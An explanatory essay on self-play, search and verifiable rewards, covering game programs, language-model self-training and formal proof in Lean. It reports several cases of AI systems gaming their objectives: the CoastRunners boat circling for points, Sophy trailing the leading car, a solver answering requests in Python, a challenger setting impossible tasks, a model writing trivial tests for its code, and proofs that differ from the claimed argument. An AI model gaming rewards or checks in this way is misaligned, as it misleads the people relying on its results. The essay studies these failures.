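Diplomacy is zero-sum, since the scores always add up to 100%, but it has more than two players and rewards shared habits. A support order has to match the attack exactly, so a plan fails if two allies both try to support or if each attacks a different place. Several sets of habits may work equally well for groups that share them.

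Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play with no human data. In a two-player version of the game, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. An opponent trained to exploit DORA still beat it in at least 85% of games, so DORA was not close to an equilibrium despite its superhuman strength.

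In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One player | Six opponents | Its average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
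| The same program | DORA | 3.2% |

Ranking these programs by strength makes little sense, because each does badly among players with other habits. Even two runs of the same method produce programs that play poorly together. The program that started from human games did far better among human-like players, even though it was also trained by self-play.

The method that worked best with people keeps human play as an anchor throughout training. Jacob and colleagues have the program maximise

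expected score − λ × (distance from a policy that imitates people)

This has the same form as the penalty in RLHF, so once the program's estimates settle, its odds of choosing one move over another are again the starting odds, in this case the human odds, times exp(difference in expected score / λ). If people choose move X 90% of the time and move Y 10%, but Y's expected score is five percentage points higher, the program plays Y about 15% of the time with λ at 0.1 and about 94% with λ at 0.01. In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found that anchored search predicted human moves better than imitation alone. At some settings, it also won more than 90% of games against the imitation network.

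Bakhtin and colleagues built a Diplomacy program, Diplodocus, that uses different values of λ for other players and for itself. It models the other players with values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so it treats some of them as staying close to human habits. After the first turn it uses 0.0001 for its own moves, so it chooses them almost entirely by what scores best against such players.

Two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs played 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. The best human scored 25%, but over only 13 games. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%, about what an average player would get.

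The researchers say these results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, since its average is uncertain by about four points either way. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Staying close to human play can hold a program back in Go, but it made Diplodocus stronger because the program learned from human games what its partners would do.

### Gran Turismo: rules that need a steward

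Gran Turismo Sport is a realistic racing game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a program from Sony AI that plays it. The game runs only on PlayStations and in real time, so Sony could not run millions of fast games as DeepMind did with Go. Sony used 10 to 20 consoles with up to 20 cars on each and collected more than 45,000 hours of driving in a little over a week.

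Sony first rewarded its racing program, Sophy, for progress along the track and penalized it for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. That was enough for superhuman lap times. On one track, Sophy's average lap was about as fast as the best lap by any of more than 17,700 players. But in a race against a fast opponent, Sophy learned to follow the car in front, because following earned a large reward without the risk of a crash. Sony had to add a reward for overtaking and an equal penalty for being overtaken.

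Racing drivers must also avoid unfair contact with other cars. Some contact is acceptable, and human stewards consider the whole situation when deciding who deserves a penalty. The rules are too vague to turn into code. Wurman and colleagues tried several formulas for assigning blame, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting programs much too aggressive. The researchers finally penalised Sophy for every collision, whoever was at fault. This is stricter than the real rules, but a program can apply it without a steward.

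Self-play also failed in a way that does not occur in Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the program. People sometimes brake slightly early before a corner, but copies of Sophy did not, so a Sophy trained only against itself could run into a human driver and be penalised for the human's imprecision. Sony therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of older versions of itself and the game's slower built-in drivers. It also asked a retired competitive player to pick important situations that rarely arise by chance, such as overtaking in another car's slipstream, and had Sophy practise them.

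In July 2021 Sophy beat top players in time trials but lost the head-to-head races, according to ScienceAlert. An improved version won a rematch in October against four of the world's best players. Four copies of Sophy took first and second place in all three races and won by 104 points to 52.

### CoastRunners: a score that is not the aim

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by finishing the race. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to maximize its score. OpenAI had expected the program to learn to race, but it found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

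The game had almost every feature of Go, including closed rules and an exact score that a computer could check easily, but the score didn't match what the designers wanted. Longer training or better search would have made the problem worse by finding better ways to collect points. The failure didn't show in the score, so a person had to watch the boat to notice it. Sophy's habit of following the car in front was a milder version of the same mistake, which Sony could spot because it cared about who finished first.

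| Missing feature | Game | What went wrong | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rules | Gran Turismo | Fair driving depends on a steward's judgment | A penalty for every collision, with stewards and test drivers to judge the results |
| Cheap simulation | Gran Turismo | The game ran only in real time, and important situations were rare | Many cars per console and hand-picked practice situations |
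| Short games | Dota 2 | The result came too late to teach early decisions efficiently | Hand-weighted rewards for gold, kills and other events |
| A self-play opponent that teaches enough | StarCraft II | Self-play missed strategies and could go round in circles | Human games and a league with exploiters |
| Only two players | Diplomacy | Self-play produced habits that human partners did not share | A penalty for moving away from human play |
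| A result that matches the aim | StarCraft II | A program could win through speed instead of strategy | Limits on its actions and its view of the map |
| A result that matches the aim | CoastRunners | The program scored highly without finishing | Someone to watch the boat and notice |

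## Self-play and search in language models

Some tasks for language models, such as maths problems with known answers and code with tests, can be scored almost as strictly as a game of Go. But they have no opponent that improves along with the model, and no search method that reliably finds a better next step. Researchers have tried to supply both.

### Training with verifiable rewards

Training with verifiable rewards repeats four steps:

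1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, say 16. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training software compares each reward with the rest of the group.
4. It makes every token in the better answers more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely.

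Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, use a common formula for the third step, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization):

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each fail −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. SPADE caps each update, so training gains nothing from making a good answer more than 1.28 times as probable as before.

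If all 16 answers pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the chance of this as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the model's chance of solving the problem and G is the size of the group. With 16 answers, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time teaches it nothing in 85% of groups. For a problem that it solves 10% of the time the figure is 19%, and at 50% it is close to zero. Larger groups help, but they are expensive. To have an even chance of at least one pass, the model has to write 69 answers if it solves the problem 1% of the time and 693 if it solves it 0.1% of the time.

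Developers of language models have to find training problems of the right difficulty, and keep finding harder ones as the models improve. AlphaZero did not have this problem, because a program that plays against itself wins about half its decisive games however strong it becomes.

The method became widely known in January 2025 through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers took a model that had only learned to predict text, skipped the usual stage of imitating human example answers, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for using the required format. Its score on AIME, a US maths competition for school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its answers grew longer, and it often went back to check a step or try another approach, although it was not rewarded directly for doing so.

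The name DeepSeek-R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with a network trained on a huge amount of human writing, and its problems also came from people. A network that wrote random text would almost never give a correct answer, so nearly every group of attempts would contain only failures, and the network would learn nothing from them.

By 2026 developers had extended the method from single questions to long tasks in which a model uses tools. Each task needs an environment, a program the model can act in, with code that scores the result. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite reports that major AI companies were considering budgets of more than $1 billion a year for environments. People took five months to generate the data for AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. Once a model passes every task in a fixed set of environments, it stops learning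 from them.

### One result for thousands of tokens

A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the average amount is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass/fail result gives 1 bit of information on average when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The answer may contain thousands of tokens, and training on this one result raises or lowers the probability of all of them, including those that had nothing to do with the outcome.

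In a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang illustrates the difficulty with an imagined match. Jang, a robotics researcher formerly at Google, had been rebuilding AlphaGo with AI coding tools. He imagines two nearly identical programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games because it happened to play a single better move in one of them. If training reinforces the winner's moves in each game, the other 99 games only teach the program to play as it already does. Jang says the method can still work with millions of games. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, recalls that Karpathy described this way of training language models as "sucking supervision through a straw".

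We can use the earlier calculation for two Go moves to estimate how many answers are needed to tell whether one sentence helps. If the sentence raises an answer's chance of passing from 50% to 51%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 39,000 answers with it and as many without it.

AlphaZero gets a separate training target for every move. In the earlier example of a search correcting a bad prior, the search's visit shares differed from the network's probabilities by about 1.8 bits in one position. That is more information than a pass-or-fail grade can give about a whole answer, though the correction in most positions is much smaller.

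AlphaZero also sees only one result per game, and it gets this extra information from its value estimate and its search. Training for language models could in principle do something similar by estimating how likely a half-finished answer is to succeed and rewarding steps that raise the estimate. Jang describes this as what reinforcement learning ideally does, but says it's tricky in practice because it needs a good estimate of average performance from each point.

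### Why tree search has helped less

Jang gives two main reasons why Monte Carlo tree search suits Go. A finished game has a definite result, so a network can learn to estimate who is winning, which lets the search stop long before the end of the game. The number of possible moves is also small enough for the search to return to the same move many times.

The formula that guides AlphaGo's search depends on visiting the same moves repeatedly. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and a single token is rarely a meaningful move. If the search treats whole sentences as moves, it will almost never sample the same one twice. After 40 simulations, it would have 40 different sentences, each with one visit, or 2.5% of the total. A training target made from those shares would not show which sentence was best.

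A researcher could score each sentence with a value estimate instead of counting visits, but then the method relies on that estimate being right. Jang also suspects that AlphaGo's formula would be too greedy for reasoning in language, because it could favour thoughts that are obviously correct but don't lead to a solution.

Google researchers tried tree structures for reasoning in 2023 or 2024, and Jang thinks it is still an open question whether search can help language models. He expects search to suit mathematics better than, say, a business negotiation, because a mathematician can back up and see which paths look promising.

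Something like search already happens inside a model's answers. A model may try one approach, write that it doesn't work and start another. Jang agrees that this looks like human reasoning without an explicit tree. Patel draws a further parallel with the researcher Andy Jones's 2021 work on a board game, which showed that a program with less training could match one with more by searching more. Language models have since shown a similar tradeoff, with better results when they reason longer.

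### The argument about Move 37

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, thinks the similarity is superficial. He argued this in an essay for MIT Technology Review in early October 2026, after leaving Google DeepMind to start a company. ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, a Japanese summary under his byline, states his central claim that Move 37, which people describe as a product of machine intuition, came from a search that compared future developments, and that today's language models lack this kind of reasoning.

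机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) gives the argument in more detail. AlphaGo's policy network, which served as its intuition, would have rejected the move on its own. Graepel uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and he thinks a language model has only the fast kind. In his view, when it writes out its reasoning before answering, it is still just predicting the next token for longer.

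He lists three shortcomings of language models. They have no explicit record of which hypotheses they are considering and how confident they are in each. They don't separate what they know from how they use it. And the reasoning they write down may not be how they reached the answer. He proposes a system that records its hypotheses and its confidence in each, and updates them step by step. Language models would suggest what to do next, and an independent referee would judge each step by how much uncertainty it removed.

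David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that all three criticisms apply to people too. Graepel answered that people also reason badly on their own, do better with pen and paper, and do best when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud concluded that giving language models similar tools should then be enough, and asked whether Graepel planned to build this.

Graepel is right about how AlphaGo found Move 37, but a network that only predicts the next move may still be able to learn what a search would find. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing its most probable move without any search, was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui using search. The network had trained on the results of searches, so search was necessary for training but less so afterwards.

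Language models are at a disadvantage to AlphaGo in exploring. AlphaGo's search eventually tries even a move that its network rates at 1 in 10,000, such as Move 37, but training with verifiable rewards can only reinforce what the model writes. If the key step in a solution has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing in an answer, it will turn up in about one in every 625 groups of 16 answers. If the solution needs two such steps, and they are independent, both will appear in one answer in 100 million on average. GRPO heavily rewards an answer that passes when the rest of its group fails, so the main obstacle is finding one.

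### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, the opponent also provides the training problems. Every position AlphaZero trained on came from its own games and was at about the right difficulty. Researchers have tried to reproduce this for language models by having one model, or two copies of it, write tasks and solve them. The designs differ mainly in what checks whether a solution is correct.

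In Absolute Zero, from 2025, a model writes short programs and then predicts their output, finds an input that gives a certain output, or reconstructs the program from examples. Running the code shows whether the model was right. R-Zero, from the same year, trains a challenger and a solver that start from the same model. With no outside check, it takes the solver's most common answer as correct. This works while the solver is usually right, but the solver's samples share the same errors. As the challenger's questions became harder, more of the answers R-Zero took as correct were wrong.

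SPIRAL has a model play simple text games against itself, including tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker. The rules decide the winner, as in Go. SPIRAL reports that a small model trained this way also got better at maths problems it had not trained on. But perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so a model soon has little left to learn from a game this simple.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta as both a challenger, which writes requests, and a solver, which answers them. A reward model trained on preferences scores the answers. The solver is trained to raise the score and the challenger to lower it, which makes the game zero-sum.

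The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons against the original model, with GPT-4o as judge. This is an improvement, since the original model won, tied and lost about a third of the time each when compared with itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of requests, reached 40.9%, so self-play did about as well without those requests.

Kuba and colleagues write that the zero-sum game eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense" in some runs. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful. The challenger, meanwhile, has an incentive to make impossible requests, because they give the solver the lowest score. After 1,000 rounds, it was asking for instructions to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres on the air in a scuba tank. A Go player can't set the opponent an impossible task, because the opponent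 can always win a game that has only just begun.

The researchers fixed this by having the original model rate the quality of each request and answer on a seven-point scale, and adding the rating to both players' rewards. They say training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But the game was no longer zero-sum, and the rewards now depended partly on the original model's judgment.

**SPADE.** Liu, Yu and colleagues have the model write whole environments. As designer it writes a small game in Python, including the code that scores it, along with a hint. As agent it plays the game both with and without the hint. The designer's reward includes

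agent's average score with the hint − average score without it

The designer's raw reward is zero for a game that the agent always wins and for an impossible one. In one example, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65, so the raw reward was 0.35. In practice, this makes up 40% of the total reward. The other 60% depends on how often the agent wins, and is highest for win rates between 40% and 60%.

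The researchers compared SPADE with training on RLVE, a fixed set of environments written by people. The model has about 30 billion parameters, and the scores are percentages on tests that it had not trained on:

| Test | Before training | Fixed environments | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (two tests) | 67.5 | 63.4 | 68.6 |
| Science questions | 70.4 | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| Programming | 43.2 | 42.5 | 47.3 |
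| Generated puzzles (four tests) | 38.3 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| Average of all eight | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE gained 8.1 points on average, but about four fifths of the gain came from the puzzles, the tests most like its training games. Scores on competition maths barely changed, and SPADE beat the fixed environments on those problems partly because they made the model worse.

A second experiment with simulated tools showed the same pattern. The gain was 13.9 points on the test most similar to the generated tasks and 3.6 on the least similar. Late in the main run, the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the new games. The rest were too easy or too hard to teach it much.

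In SPADE, the model writes the code that serves as referee. The system checks that the code runs, but a game can run and still reward the wrong thing. Scores on outside tests would reveal this only if it happened often.

**Explorer-Zero.** Liu, Belli and colleagues deal with impossible tasks in another way. Their proposer first explores an existing environment, such as AppWorld, and carries out a task itself. It then writes the instructions, and the system saves the state it reached. A solver passes if it ends in a matching state, so every task is one that the proposer has already completed. The proposer's reward for difficulty is

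1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the solver's pass rate. This gives 1 for a task solved half the time and 0.2 for one solved 10% of the time.

In Explorer-Zero, the proposer also marks subtasks along the way, and a solver that fails the whole task gets credit for the fraction of subtasks it completed. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, but some complete one of its four subtasks and others complete three, the model can still learn from them.

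Explorer-Zero, a self-play method, completed 59.67% of AppWorld tasks with a 30-billion-parameter model. The best other self-play method tested reached 51.93%, and reinforcement learning on tasks written by people reached 62.65%. In all three environments tested, self-play followed by training on human-written tasks did better than training on those tasks alone.

Checking against a saved state could also fail a solver that does the job equally well but leaves a different state. The instructions might not quite match what the proposer did, either. An automatic filter rejects tasks that mention apps or objects the proposer never used, but this check is fairly loose.

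### New abilities or old ones made reliable

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University questioned whether training with verifiable rewards teaches a model anything new. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but with hundreds the original models caught up and often overtook them. This suggested that training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve and had narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

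A simple case shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the original model solves two problems 5% of the time each. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.1%. With one attempt at each problem, the original model averages a 5% success rate and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the original would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve the second only 23% of the time.

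Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, trained models did better. Researchers at Nvidia reported that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve problems that the original model failed in every attempt.

Success after many attempts is also weak evidence that the original model already had an ability. A player who chooses legal Go moves at random has some tiny chance of beating Lee Sedol, so it would succeed with enough attempts, but that doesn't mean AlphaGo Zero learned nothing new when it started from random play. Training can reinforce a solution that turns up once in 200 answers, but one that turns up once in a billion is too rare for the model to find.

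The worry about narrowing is better supported. AlphaGo's developers saw something similar when the network trained by imitation gave the search better suggestions than the stronger network trained on wins. If training makes a model stop trying unusual approaches, later discoveries become less likely. The main results for SPADE and Explorer-Zero don't show whether this happens, because they measure how often a model succeeds, not how many problems it can solve at all.

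### Whether self-training soon runs out

The essayist Gwern Branwen asks whether the improvement in each such scheme comes from new data or from more computation on what the model already knows. Go is unusual because its rules contain everything there is to know about the game, so computation alone produces new data. A language model that trains on its own output learns to quickly reach answers it could already reach slowly. Gwern thinks these gains run out after two or three rounds, because by then training has made the model rate all its answers highly and it can no longer pick out the better ones.

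The limit may still be high in practice. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and a model for which this is also true can keep improving until it writes answers as well as it judges them.

SPADE lasted much longer than two or three rounds. Its designer wrote a new set of games every 4 steps for 400 steps, or about 100 sets, and the gains on outside tests continued until late in the run. Each of these rounds changes the model much less than a full round of self-training, so the round counts aren't directly comparable.

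But SPADE also drew on human writing. Its designer read passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents while writing the games. The researchers measured the variety of the games on a scale where 1 means that all are different. With the documents, the score was 0.68. Without them, it was 0.04, as if 100 games contained only about four distinct ones. A version that kept the documents but did not train the designer scored 0.70, so the variety came from the human writing, as Gwern's argument would predict. Training the designer helped keep the games at a useful difficulty.

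Explorer-Zero gets new data by exploring apps, which may respond in ways the model didn't expect. People built the apps, but they don't have to write tasks for the model. The apps are a closed world like a Go board, though much smaller. Once a model has learned what can be done in them, it needs a new environment to keep improving.

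## Formal mathematics as the closest case in language

Many of these self-training methods have only a weak way to check a model's output. Mathematical proofs can be checked much more strictly. If a model writes a proof in the formal language of a proof assistant, a program can check every step, and nobody has to find the argument convincing.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof assistant behind most recent AI work on mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended. The user writes a statement and then a list of commands, called tactics, that prove it. This short example proves that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

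```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It gives the name h to the assumption that P and Q both hold (∧ means "and") and claims Q ∧ P. The other lines are tactics. The first splits the goal into two halves, and the next two take each half from the assumption:

| After | Still to prove |
|---|---|
| The statement | Q ∧ P |
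| `constructor` | Q, then P |
| `exact h.right` | P |
| `exact h.left` | Nothing |

Tactics are programs and can have bugs, so Lean has them build a full record of the argument, called a proof term. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that record against basic rules of logic. The kernel could have bugs too, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

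Lean also lets a user leave a gap in a proof, marked `sorry`, or declare any claim an axiom, which needs no proof. Developers therefore have to check that a finished proof has no gaps and uses only the standard axioms.

The parts of a Lean proof correspond fairly closely to those of a Go game:

| Go | Lean |
|---|---|
| Position | The assumptions and the goals still to prove |
| Legal move | Any tactic that runs without an error |
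| Win | No goals left, and the kernel accepts the proof |
| Loss | None, since an attempt only runs out of time |
| Opponent | None |
| Starting position | A statement that someone has to write |

A failed proof attempt in Lean gives much less information than a lost game, because the statement may be false, or it may be true and the search was too short.

### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

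Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how far away a proof is. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it learned first from human material, starting with about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written mathematics.

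AlphaProof next needed problems to practise on. Mathematics has no starting position, like Go's empty board, from which self-play can reach every problem, and people had written few problems in Lean. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

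Many of the translations were wrong. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the first attempt was right for 60% overall, 81% in algebra and only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. These errors mattered little for training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

The training loop has four steps:

1. A program called the matchmaker picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it.
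2. AlphaProof searches for a sequence of tactics that does so.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. The network trains on the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with some of the human steps from Mathlib.

Unlike self-play, AlphaProof needs rules for choosing which statements to work on and how long to search. Its matchmaker gives priority to statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and lower priority to those AlphaProof always or never solves. The matchmaker also allows a longer search after each failure.

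AlphaProof's search chooses tactics with nearly the same formula as AlphaZero. The reward is −1 for every tactic, so the value estimate predicts how many more tactics a proof needs. When a tactic splits a goal into several, each must be proved, and the search works first on the one that looks hardest, much as a Go search concentrates on the opponent's strongest reply.

When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts towards the reward. If the two parts need 3 and 7 more tactics, the reward is −8, including the tactic that made the split. If they need 5 and 5, it is −6, although both proofs use 11 tactics. This encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly.

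Because a tactic is a piece of text, the search can't list every possible one. AlphaProof samples several at each position and samples more at positions it visits often. If two differently written tactics leave the same goals, it keeps only one. Tree search has trouble with ordinary sentences because they almost never repeat. Formal mathematics reduces this problem because Lean can show that two tactics had the same effect.

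AlphaZero learns from lost games as well as won ones, but AlphaProof discards its failed searches. It learns nothing from a statement if it finds neither a proof nor a disproof, just as a language model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 of its answers are wrong. The number of statements AlphaProof could neither prove nor disprove fell steadily over 80,000 TPU-days of training.

### Extra training on one hard problem

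When a long search fails to solve a problem, DeepMind repeats the training loop on variants of that problem. Gemini writes simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and a program makes small changes to the assumptions or the goal. The best variants become starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these and on the original problem.

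Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
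| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system listed solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. The gains from extra computation are large, but the last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first. Results also differ greatly by subject. With variants, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. The faulty translations in combinatorics may be one reason, because they gave AlphaProof less practice on the intended problems.

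### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, so the result does not show whether the system could understand the original questions. One combinatorics problem was so hard to express in Lean that the experts' first day of attempts failed.

Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that…". Gemini proposed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them in searches of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

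AlphaProof then proved problems 1, 2 and 6, with two to three days of extra training for each, whereas contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. Problem 6 was the hardest that year, and only five contestants solved it. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, while AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked AlphaProof's proofs by the official rules and gave them full points. Together, the two systems scored 28 of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

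AlphaProof's results are good evidence that AlphaZero's approach works when a proof checker verifies the output. They don't show superhuman mathematical ability, because the system took far longer than the contestants and people already knew how to solve the problems.

### Formal provers since AlphaProof

Later systems did much better on contests. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. It still uses Monte Carlo tree search, combined with a model that reasons informally.

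Researchers have also tried formal provers on open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent settled 9 of 353 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing Lean code and checking it, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest. So with a strong enough language model, an elaborate search may do more to cut costs than to add ability.

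### Proofs in ordinary language and the 722 manuscripts

The most striking results of 2026 came from general language models that reason in ordinary language, with Lean used afterwards as a check. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described work by an early internal version of GPT-6 Astra. The model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into papers, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for an earlier model.

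A checked proof can still be less original than it seems. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had claimed there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade. The kernel checks only whether the steps are valid, so people had to notice the poorly credited ideas.

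On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about three hours of computation on ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions included a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects and a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers.

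OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many but not all of the manuscripts, and it warned that results without one could contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results. Experts therefore still have to check any manuscript without a Lean proof. A manuscript with one is much more likely to be correct, provided the formal statement matches what the manuscript claims.

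### A careless statement that is trivially true

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is what its author meant. Subtraction is a common source of mistakes because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and subtraction among them stops there, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

Suppose someone claims that n² − 10n + 20 is never negative when n is a natural number. The claim is false, because at n = 5 the result is −5. A careless translation into Lean is nevertheless easy to prove:

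```
example (n : ℕ) : n^2 - 10*n + 20 ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The symbol ℕ makes n a natural number, so Lean does all the arithmetic in natural numbers:

| n | Ordinary arithmetic | Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | −5 | 20 |
| 12 | 44 | 44 |

The proof after `:=` uses only the fact that natural numbers are never negative. The kernel correctly accepts it, but the theorem doesn't express the intended claim. If the author writes ℤ (the integers) instead of ℕ, the statement becomes false and this proof fails. Lean's rule that subtraction in ℕ stops at 0 can also make a true claim false. For example, (n − 5) + 5 = n fails in ℕ when n is 3, because 3 − 5 is 0 and the left side is therefore 5.

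Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. Any conclusion follows from "x is greater than 3 and less than 2", so Lean accepts a proof of any conclusion. Hubert and colleagues found statements with contradictory assumptions, and others that were false, in miniF2F, a widely used set of test problems. They corrected these statements before testing AlphaProof.

These errors did little harm in AlphaProof's training because the translator got no reward when AlphaProof found a proof. If a developer rewarded one system for translating a problem and then proving its own translation, training would favour translations that are easy to prove. Similarly, a model in the MONA experiments learned to write trivial tests for its own code.

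DeepMind instead started with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated. It kept a new translation for training only if AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to an expert's. Lean could check the equivalence, but people had to write the correct translation first.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

The proof that Lean checks can also differ from the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a deliberately wrong proof into Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The wrong proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0, when the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so someone who saw only that Lean had accepted Astra's proof might think the original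 argument was right.

The researchers found mismatches in a much more important case. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time. Its paper came with a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper controls the solution of an equation using four extra derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves a weaker result. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean, proved by a different argument.

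Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code does not verify OpenAI's written proof, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models produced two distinct proofs.

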